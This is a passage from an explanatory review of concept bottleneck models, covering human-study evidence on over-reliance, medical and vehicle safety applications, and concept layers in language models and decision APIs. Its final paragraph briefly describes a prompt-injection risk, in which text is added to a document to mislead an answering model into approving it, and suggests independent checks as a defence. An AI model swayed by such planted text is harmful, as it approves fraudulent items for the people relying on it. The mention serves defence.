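Suppose doctors are right 85 percent of the time when they use a CBM. They might have done as well alone, or with the model's label and no concepts. To find out what the concepts add, a study needs four groups doing the same task:

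- people with no help
- people who see only the model's label
- people who see the label and the concepts
- people who see both and can edit the concepts

The difference between the first and second groups measures the value of the advice, the difference between the second and third measures the value of seeing concepts, and the difference between the third and fourth measures the value of correcting them.

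A study that leaves out the group working without help can be misleading. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, asked 69 physicians to diagnose chest x-rays, a third of which the model got wrong. On those x-rays, physicians who saw the model's label were right only 27 percent of the time, but physicians with no help were right 24 percent of the time, so the low accuracy was probably due to hard cases rather than the model's wrong labels.

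Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure over-reliance, the habit of accepting wrong advice, as the share of a model's wrong answers that people accept. Groups can differ in over-reliance but have the same overall accuracy. In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One group accepts 85 percent of the model's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, and so gets 68 + 12 = 80 questions right. Another accepts 95 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones, and gets 76 + 4 = 80. The first group catches 12 of the model's 20 mistakes, while the second catches 4.

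### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran all four conditions with 705 people recruited online in the UK. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items in a single condition, without learning which answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten.

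The model used six yes-or-no concepts in each task, three pointing to each answer. For example, "time pressure" suggested fraud and "striped chest" suggested a Savannah sparrow. People in the editing condition could click on a concept to switch it and see at once whether the label changed.

Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but whether it has an "operational tone" is a matter of opinion. The bird task is the reverse, since few people know these sparrows but anyone can look for stripes. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90 percent of the bird labels and 74 percent of the email labels. For the birds, the researchers used only photographs that clearly showed the relevant parts and checked the concept labels by hand. This avoids the usual problem with labels copied from the species, which may not match what a particular photograph shows.

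| Help from the model | Emails: right answers | Birds: right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from each other. On birds, both conditions with concepts were significantly better than no help, and the label alone was not. But neither condition with concepts (82 and 83 percent) was significantly better than the label alone (79 percent), so the results don't show that the concepts made the difference.

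For emails, seeing the model's concepts may have reduced people's over-reliance on the model. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the label. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and people who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

There was no such effect for birds. When the model was right, people with help were right 85 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent without help. When the model was wrong, the reported averages imply that people were right about 70 percent of the time without help and only about 50 to 60 percent with it. None of the differences on wrong items was significant, but they were all in the direction of over-reliance.

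### The third who never edited

People edited wrong concepts more often than right ones, but left most of the wrong ones unchanged. On emails, they changed 22 percent of the wrong concepts and 9 percent of the right ones. On birds, the figures were 33 and 5 percent. Of the people who could edit concepts, 36 percent on emails and 35 percent on birds never did.

Editing was associated with more accurate answers only for birds, where people were right on 88 percent of the items they edited and 79 percent of those they didn't. For emails, the figures were 82 and 83 percent.

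In the bird study, people who could edit the concepts were more accurate than people shown only the label, but only after Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 who never made an edit. The remaining 56 were right 86 percent of the time, against 79 percent for the label-only group (p = 0.049). Excluding the 30 raised the average because they were right only about 77 percent of the time, judging from the reported figures.

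That figure is a reason to doubt the comparison. These 30 people saw the same labels and concepts as the group that couldn't edit, who were right 82 percent of the time. With so few people, the gap may be chance, but it may also mean that those who never edited were already less careful. The label-only group presumably had careless members too, but nobody can identify them because they had nothing to edit. The comparison is therefore between the more careful members of one group and everyone in another. This self-selection undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable.

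Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because removing non-users from the email study brought no comparable improvement. Their own tables weaken this argument, because they show that the email result also improved, though by less. Removing non-users raised the editing group's odds of a right answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people on emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times on birds.

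Comparing the whole groups gives a rough estimate that avoids self-selection. Being able to edit raised accuracy on birds from 82 to 83 percent. If it made no difference to the 35 percent who ignored the option, the rest gained about 1 / 0.65 = 1.5 percentage points. Rounding alone could put that gain anywhere from about 0 to 3 points, which is still well below the 7-point gap between 79 and 86 percent.

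Results from the people who did edit give better evidence that editing helped. On the bird task, they were right more often on the items they edited than on the others, and differences between careful and careless people cannot easily explain this. But they chose which birds to edit, and may have chosen the ones whose errors were easiest to see.

Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people from the bird study for failing an attention check, 130 of them from the group with no help and only 9 from the group that could edit. The unaided people who remained were probably more attentive than average, which would make the benefit of help look smaller than it is.

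### When the label is right and a concept is wrong

Visible mistakes in the concepts can also make people reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the model labelled correctly, people who could only look at the concepts seemed less likely to accept the label when more of the concepts were wrong. People who could edit the concepts showed no such tendency. The difference between the two groups was small and only just significant (p = 0.042).

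*ReCAP* (2026) examined methods that give a clinician a short series of concepts to review. With the strongest existing method, 27 percent of correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrong concept, compared with 9.6 percent for the method the paper proposes. An accuracy test would count these diagnoses as successes, but a doctor who checks the concepts may well lose confidence in the diagnosis.

### Blackjack players and dermatologists

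*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier studies, which are too small to settle much but include medical experts. In the first, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a CBM that suggested moves. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. Half of the players had an accurate model, and the other half had one that often misidentified cards because it was trained on aces and sevens of a different design.

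With the accurate model, players who saw only its suggestions chose the best move 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 91.0 percent for players who also saw concepts. With the inaccurate model, the figures were 78.1 and 81.4 percent. The combined difference was significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-sided test, which does not test for the possibility that concepts do harm. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Editing did not significantly improve the results further, and fewer than half of the players who could edit did so.

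In the second study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs of either melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. They were right 78 percent of the time and the model 70 percent. All the doctors could see and edit the concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped.

Doctors' diagnoses matched the model's 82 percent of the time when they edited none of its concepts, and matched its original diagnosis 66 percent of the time when they edited some. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing keeps trust in line with the model's accuracy. But the disagreement may have led to the editing, since a doctor who already disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to change the concepts behind it. Doctors who edited were about as accurate overall as those who didn't (78.6 against 78.0 percent).

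The edits had mixed effects. In the dermatology model, they improved the accuracy of the concepts or left it about the same, but mostly failed to make the diagnoses more accurate. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 edits changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gives weight to different concepts than people do. The training method may also be a cause, because Shin and colleagues' simulated corrections had already increased the errors of some CBMs on the same collection of skin images. With the inaccurate Blackjack model, edits improved the suggested moves or left them as good as before.

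Another weakness Bogani and colleagues point out is that people had to set yes-or-no concepts with a slider, and it is unclear what someone means by moving "the dealer has a ten" to 0.6.

### How many concepts people can check

Six concepts fit easily on a screen, but the usual bird model has 112. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how people cope with longer lists. They recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs of places. Three groups marked which concepts were present, from a list of 8, 16 or 32. Their marks determined a score for each of four possible answers, and they then predicted which answer the model would give. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each answer.

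| What people saw | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Participants spent more time in total on longer lists of concepts, but their time per concept fell from 2.2 seconds to 1.4, and they missed more of the concepts that were present. Concepts helped them predict the model's answer only slightly more than example photographs did.

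The last column is relevant to correction. The researchers used only photographs for which the true concept values gave the model's answer, so a person who marked every concept correctly would have been right every time. People were right only about 64 percent of the time because they made mistakes about the concepts. The simulations that replace every predicted concept with its recorded value leave out such mistakes.

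Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to trade an explanation's simplicity against how often it matches the model. Of the participants, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64. The researchers recommend fewer than 32. The participants had little knowledge of machine learning and were looking at everyday scenes. A radiologist would recognise ten knee features much faster.

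### Over-reliance with other kinds of explanation

Most evidence on over-reliance comes from studies of explanations other than concepts. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is the clinical study closest to the knee example. In it, 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, each reviewed 80 chest x-rays. A model suggested one finding per x-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 percent of the time. It gave no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both kinds.

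Overall accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. But when the model was wrong, people with a written explanation were right less often than people with a saliency map (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). The written explanations were the most popular. People thought the model was 17 percent less accurate with saliency maps than with written explanations, although the same network made the suggestions in both conditions.

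Explanations misled people most when the model's suggestion was wrong but radiologists had rated the explanation as largely correct. With a written explanation of this kind, people were about 10 percent more likely to agree with the model than with no explanation. An explanation can describe real features of an x-ray but attach them to the wrong disease. A CBM can do the same if its concept scores are right but its label is wrong, and its list of accurate findings might reassure a doctor just as a written explanation does. Kayser and colleagues did not test concept lists, which are shorter than prose and easier to check one item at a time.

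Ease of checking was the important factor in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Their 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. To explain its advice, the simulated AI highlighted a path to the exit it suggested. When that exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance, because following a path is much easier than solving such a maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information but were hard to follow, and they reduced over-reliance no more than giving no explanation did. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.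 People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Bogani and colleagues' results partly fit this. In the bird task, a striped chest is easy to check and the sparrows are hard to tell apart, so concepts should be worth the effort, and people did correct more of the wrong concepts there. But the reduction in over-reliance appeared on emails, where the concepts were harder to judge. The maze explanation also had an advantage over a CBM's concepts, because a wrong answer always came with a visible fault, while a CBM can give a wrong label with no errors in its concept list.

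People also need some knowledge of the task to catch a model's mistakes. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes or classifying biographies. Some overrode the model because they were already confident of another answer, some because the explanation relied on a feature they thought irrelevant, and some because they suspected that the model couldn't handle the case. Explanations that scored each feature's contribution increased over-reliance. Showing two similar past cases with their true answers reduced it, partly because people could see where the model had gone wrong before. A list of concepts mainly helps people notice when a model relies on something irrelevant, and only if they know which concepts should matter.

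In Solomon and colleagues' study, by contrast, physicians who saw confirmed examples of the suggested disease were right 27 percent of the time when the model was wrong, the same as with the label alone.

### From volunteers to experts

Studies of online volunteers can show whether people notice an obvious error and use the controls they are given, but they are a poor guide to how much a radiologist would gain. A radiologist already knows what a bone spur looks like, so she needs less help but is better able to spot a false score. She also has less time and more at stake than a small bonus. She would use the system for months, and Furby and colleagues found that editing declined within a single session, except when the Blackjack model's concepts were wrong.

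These experiments also use models that are wrong unusually often, so that there are enough errors to study. If people catch half of a model's errors, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points when the model is wrong 20 percent of the time, but by only 2.5 points when it is wrong 5 percent of the time. People could easily cancel the smaller gain by rejecting right answers.

Two-class tasks bring two further difficulties. Someone who ignores the model and guesses will agree with half of its wrong answers, which looks like over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits to lower this share to a quarter. Having only two classes also makes errors easier to correct, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. A radiologist who rejects a knee grade on a four-level scale must still choose among the other three.

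Studies with experts avoid some of these problems but are usually too small. The 12 doctors in Furby and colleagues' study gave 120 answers, so even their overall accuracy of 78 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points. Bogani and colleagues found smaller differences than that, of 2 to 4 points in overall accuracy, between the full groups who saw the label alone and those who also saw concepts. They calculated that detecting a small effect would take 85 people in each of four conditions, or 340 in all. Few hospitals could recruit that many radiologists, but a study would need far fewer if each radiologist worked under all four conditions with different x-rays, as Kayser and colleagues' participants did.

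## Concept-based models in medicine, vehicles and language models

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw et al., 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently a patient should see a specialist. The system, which was tested on scans from a London eye hospital two years before CBMs took their present form, includes an intermediate step that people can read.

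### A tissue map for eye scans

The system has two networks. A segmentation network labels every point in the scan as one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, a pocket of fluid or a flaw in the image. This produces a tissue map, which a doctor can lay over the scan and check. A classification network then receives only the map and gives the urgency of the referral and the probabilities of several eye diseases. The segmentation network was trained on 877 scans partly outlined by hand, and the classification network on 14,884 scans with a known diagnosis.

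On 997 new patients, the system recommended the wrong urgency 5.5 percent of the time, about as often as the two best of eight specialists who saw the same scans. On scans from a different manufacturer's machine, it was wrong 46.6 percent of the time. The researchers then outlined the tissues in 152 scans from the new machine and retrained the segmentation network, without changing the classification network. The error rate fell to 3.4 percent (4 of 116 patients). With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 1 to 9 percent, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

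Fluid under the retina means the same thing whichever machine recorded it, so the researchers only had to change the step from image to tissue. They did not need thousands of newly diagnosed patients to fix the system. But the tissue map did not make the system robust by itself, since almost half of the recommendations were wrong before the fix.

Using a tissue map instead of a CBM's list of scores probably helped. An outline drawn around the wrong area is visibly wrong, whereas a score for "fluid present" can be right for the wrong reason. The map also records the size, shape and position of each tissue, so it leaves out less than a short list would. But the classification network has to be a deep network too, and a doctor who agrees with the map still can't follow how it led to the recommendation.

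### Evidence from clinics

De Fauw and colleagues tested their system on scans from patients whose outcome was already known, and the CBM results on knees, skin and chest x-rays also come from stored images. A prospective trial would put the model in a clinic, follow new patients and compare their care with that of patients treated without it. A single PubMed search found no such trial of a CBM and no hospital that uses one routinely. This is only weak evidence that neither exists, because one search can easily miss a trial and PubMed doesn't list regulators' approvals.

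Researchers have applied CBMs to a growing range of medical problems. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, mentions a model of kidney-cancer survival whose concepts follow the standard system for staging tumours, and models of blood cells with concepts such as granule density. The review calls the cost of annotating concepts a major obstacle. Knab and colleagues cite a 2026 survey, focused on medical data, that sorts 17 CBMs by task type and dataset.

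Some studies of related systems compare the model with experts. *MultiTask learning AI system to assist BCC diagnosis with dual explanation* describes a telemedicine system for basal cell carcinoma (BCC), the most common skin cancer. A dermatologist outlined each visual pattern typical of the disease on 334 images, and the researchers compared the outlines with the areas that most activated the network. As with other heat maps, a good match doesn't show which feature of the area the network uses. Learning several tasks together also doesn't make the diagnosis depend on the patterns.

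In 2024, Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians test a melanoma system that names the skin features behind its answer. The clinicians trusted it more than an ordinary AI system and felt more confident, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

### A safety argument for road-work signs

Carmakers need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This is hard to make for a neural network because engineers normally check a component against a written specification, and a network learns to recognise a road-work sign from labelled pictures, without a written description of what to look for. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) used a CBM to supply some of the missing specification.

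Their example is an assistant for highway construction zones, which asks the driver to take over when the car recognises a road-work sign. The requirement is "Roadwork signs shall be detected." For an ordinary network, engineers can turn this into a minimum recall (the share of road-work signs that the network recognises) and a minimum precision. With a CBM, they can also set a minimum recall for each of the four concepts that define the sign: white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol.

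These thresholds have to be strict because small errors add up, as they did on the Sudoku boards. If the model had 99 percent recall for each concept and its errors were independent, it would detect all four concepts on only 96 percent of road-work signs.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained a CBM with 43 yes-or-no concepts on photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. Its accuracy averaged 97.34 percent over 50 training runs, compared with 99.06 percent for an ordinary network, so it made nearly three times as many errors. Its recall on road-work signs was about 2 points lower. The researchers attribute the gap partly to hard concepts, which they used to avoid leakage.

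The best CBM missed only one road-work sign, which it classified as a yield sign. It detected the white background, the red border and the triangle, which are the three concepts that define a yield sign, but not the construction symbol. The triangle on a real yield sign also points down, unlike the one on a road-work sign, but the concept list has only "triangle". If the list had included the direction, the detected concepts would not have matched a yield sign.

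The researchers also propose counting the wrong concepts to measure how badly the model failed, and a set of rules that a car could check while driving. Under these rules, the model should detect exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three numbers and three symbols. The table applies the rules to the four errors that the paper illustrates.

| True sign | Model's answer | Wrong concepts | Rules broken |
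|---|---|---|---|
| Road works | Yield | 1 | None |
| End of 80 km/h limit | End of 80 km/h limit | 1 | None |
| Beware of ice or snow | Keep right | 7 | None |
| Priority road | No entry | 3 | Two |

The rules catch the priority sign because the model detected none of its concepts. They miss the ice sign, for which the model produced a complete and plausible description of a different sign. They also miss the road-work sign, the main concern of the safety case. Counting wrong concepts ranks that failure among the mildest because the count measures how inaccurate the description is, not how dangerous the mistake is. A stricter rule could require the concepts to match one of the 43 signs exactly. This would catch the second error in the table, where the model added a red border, but it would still miss the road-work sign.

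### From the named concept to the real sign

The CBM got all 43 concepts right for 12,288 of the 12,630 test images, and it classified the sign correctly in every one of those 12,288. Costa de Araujo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's concepts and labels fit together. But each type of sign has a unique combination of concepts, so the label predictor only had to learn which of 43 combinations goes with which sign.

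The concept labels also depended only on the type of sign, as the bird labels did on the type of bird, so an encoder could recognise the whole sign and then predict the concepts assigned to that type. The four extra requirements would then test the same ability as the original one, and meeting them would add little to the safety case.

Engineers could check this with edited photographs, as in the audits of image models. For example, replacing the construction symbol with a snowflake should not change the score for the red border. The researchers warn that correlated concepts make it hard to tell whether the model has learned each one, and that the encoder can still be considered a black box.

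They expect more difficulty with pedestrians than with traffic signs, which are designed to have a few distinctive features. A person may be sitting, pushing a bicycle or half hidden behind a van, and no short list of concepts covers all of these. The experiment also tested only a single component on a benchmark, without a vehicle, so it shows how engineers could write part of a safety case but not that the resulting car would be safe.

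### Concepts for classifying text

In a language model, a concept can be a property of a passage. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a CBM takes a restaurant review and predicts concepts such as "overpriced" and "amazing flavors", then predicts whether the review is positive.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) builds concept bottleneck language models, called CB-LLMs, without human annotators. A language model lists concepts for each class, and a second model scores how closely each training text matches each concept in meaning. The developer then adds a concept layer to an existing language model, trains it to reproduce the scores, and puts a linear label predictor on top.

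Closeness in meaning is a crude measure because a review that complains "the amazing flavors are gone" is close to "amazing flavors" but reports the opposite. The researchers therefore set a score to zero when the concept belongs to a different class from the text, so a negative review gets zero for "amazing flavors". This corrects the example, but a negative review that praises the food and complains about the service also gets zero. The concept labels then partly depend on the class the model is supposed to predict from them.

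On four standard collections of reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries, CB-LLMs were about as accurate as ordinary models trained on the same texts. This is good evidence that the concept layer reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, on such tasks, but it doesn't show that each score measures the concept it is named after. Checking that requires a separate audit, as it does for annotation-free image models.

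### Concept layers in models that write

A model that writes text has a much harder task, because it must choose each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of possibilities. The text-generating version of CB-LLM uses broad concepts, such as whether a news story is about sports or business, which give very little information about the next word. The model therefore also has a layer without named concepts, and it uses both layers to choose the next token.

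If the unnamed layer also contained the topic, turning "sports" down in the concept layer would have little effect. Sun and colleagues prevent this by training a classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the classifier fail. This resembles the localisation condition for benign leakage, since the aim is to keep each concept's information where a correction acts. A user can then steer the topic of the text, but the unnamed layer still determines most of the individual words.

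In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a far longer list of concepts. The company's chief executive is Julius Adebayo, who led the tests showing that some saliency maps barely depend on the model. Steerling splits its internal representation into about 33,000 known concepts, whose meanings the developers set before training, about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model forms for itself during training, and a remainder. The three parts are added together, so the score of each possible next token also splits into three:

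score = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder.

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for more than 84 percent of the contribution to each token on average, but this figure combines known concepts, which people chose in advance, with discovered ones. In a hypothetical example, a token's score of 5.0 consists of 2.0 from known concepts, 2.2 from discovered concepts and 0.8 from the remainder. Concepts then contribute 84 percent of the score, but known concepts contribute only 40 percent. People can try to name a discovered concept by looking at the passages that activate it, but the name is a guess about a feature of the model, as with any post-hoc explanation.

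Even the known concepts need checking. Nobody could label 33,000 concepts by hand across more than a trillion tokens of training text, so software has to supply most of the labels, and its systematic mistakes will become part of what the concepts mean. A reader also can't inspect 33,000 scores for every word, and the many small scores she skips could together outweigh the few she checks.

Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports benchmark results comparable to those of similar-sized models trained on two to seven times as much data. This suggests that a concept layer need not make a small language model much worse. The makers of the strongest closed models rarely publish their size, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 32 billion for any one token. Moonshot AI trained it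 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 thus has 125 times as many parameters as Steerling and had 11 times as much training text. Steerling's results are weak evidence about models of that size. The most useful abilities of such large models, such as long chains of reasoning, may be hard to express in concepts that people chose beforehand.

### Fixed questions and a written rule

A developer can also add a bottleneck to a language model without changing its internals. In a typed decision model, the language model answers fixed questions about an input by choosing from a fixed set of options, and gives a probability for each option. The developer writes the questions and a rule that turns the answers into an action. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that such a system is a CBM, with the questions as the concepts and the rule as the label predictor.

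These models became commercial products in the autumn of 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) announced a model from the start-up TypeSafe that returns decisions with probabilities and cannot write text. OpenAI followed with its Decisions API, which it made generally available in October (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). In November, Google released a similar service that also gives probabilities for predefined options, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches new Gemini Decisions API for better decision-making in AI applications* (2026).

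*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes the three types of question that OpenAI's service accepts. A predicate asks for the probability that a statement is true, a choice asks for one of several options, and a score rates the input on a scale whose levels the developer defines. In an example from Willison's *Release* (2026), the model was asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0.

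Box, which stores business documents, uses the service to sort them and send less certain cases to a human reviewer. In Box's own test on 30 insurance certificates, the service routed them about five times as fast as OpenAI's ordinary interface and just as accurately. With only 30 cases, the test could easily miss a difference in accuracy of a few percentage points. Datadog is using the service to score the risk of computer commands written by AI agents.

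Suppose a developer wants to approve insurance certificates automatically. The model gives a probability of 0.97 that a certificate has a signature, 0.95 that it names the right company and 0.93 that it covers the right kind of work. The rule is to approve if every probability is above 0.9, and otherwise to ask a person about the uncertain question. Anyone can read this rule, and a reviewer who finds that the signature is missing can withdraw the approval by changing that answer to "no".

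The rule is less strict than it looks. If the probabilities are accurate and the errors independent, the chance that all three statements are true is

0.97 × 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.86.

About one in seven certificates with these scores would fail at least one condition and still be approved. A developer who wants 99 percent of approvals to be right should multiply the probabilities and compare the result with 0.99. The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that statements given a probability of 0.9 are true 90 percent of the time. TypeSafe trains its model, Jev, for calibration, but AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* notes that developers still need to test its accuracy on their own tasks.

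### What the written rule protects against

A written rule removes one cause of leakage, the joint training of the encoder and the label predictor. A language model that answers a developer's questions has not been trained on that developer's final decisions, and a rule with a cut-off treats 0.95 and 0.97 the same. But leakage can return if the developer replaces the rule with a label predictor trained on the graded answers to hundreds of questions. This would be easy, because OpenAI allows 400 questions per request and charges only for input. It would also give a reviewer far more answers than people can check.

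The other weaknesses of CBMs remain. If nobody thought to ask whether the certificate has expired, the rule will approve an expired one. The model also cannot answer some kinds of question. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that, according to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. To check the expiry date, the developer would need a separate program to extract the date and compare it with today's.

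Jev doesn't write text, so it can't invent a sentence or a source. Almeida writes that it can't hallucinate, but it can still give a high probability to a false statement. A wrong answer may even be harder to notice without accompanying text. Botmonster Tech found no published weights, benchmark scores or model card, the document where developers usually describe a model's training and limits. Jev is therefore a black box in both of Rudin's senses, too complicated to follow and also secret.

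The answering model may also answer one question using evidence for another, just as some encoders score a bird's tail using the image of its head. For example, it might give a high probability that a certificate is signed because the certificate looks official.

Someone who wants a certificate approved could also add text meant to mislead the model. Fixed options limit the damage because the model can only return one of the allowed answers, not a new command. But a misleading sentence could change several answers at once and make every condition in the rule appear to be met. To guard against this, the developer would need a check that does not depend on the same model, such as asking the insurer whether the policy exists.
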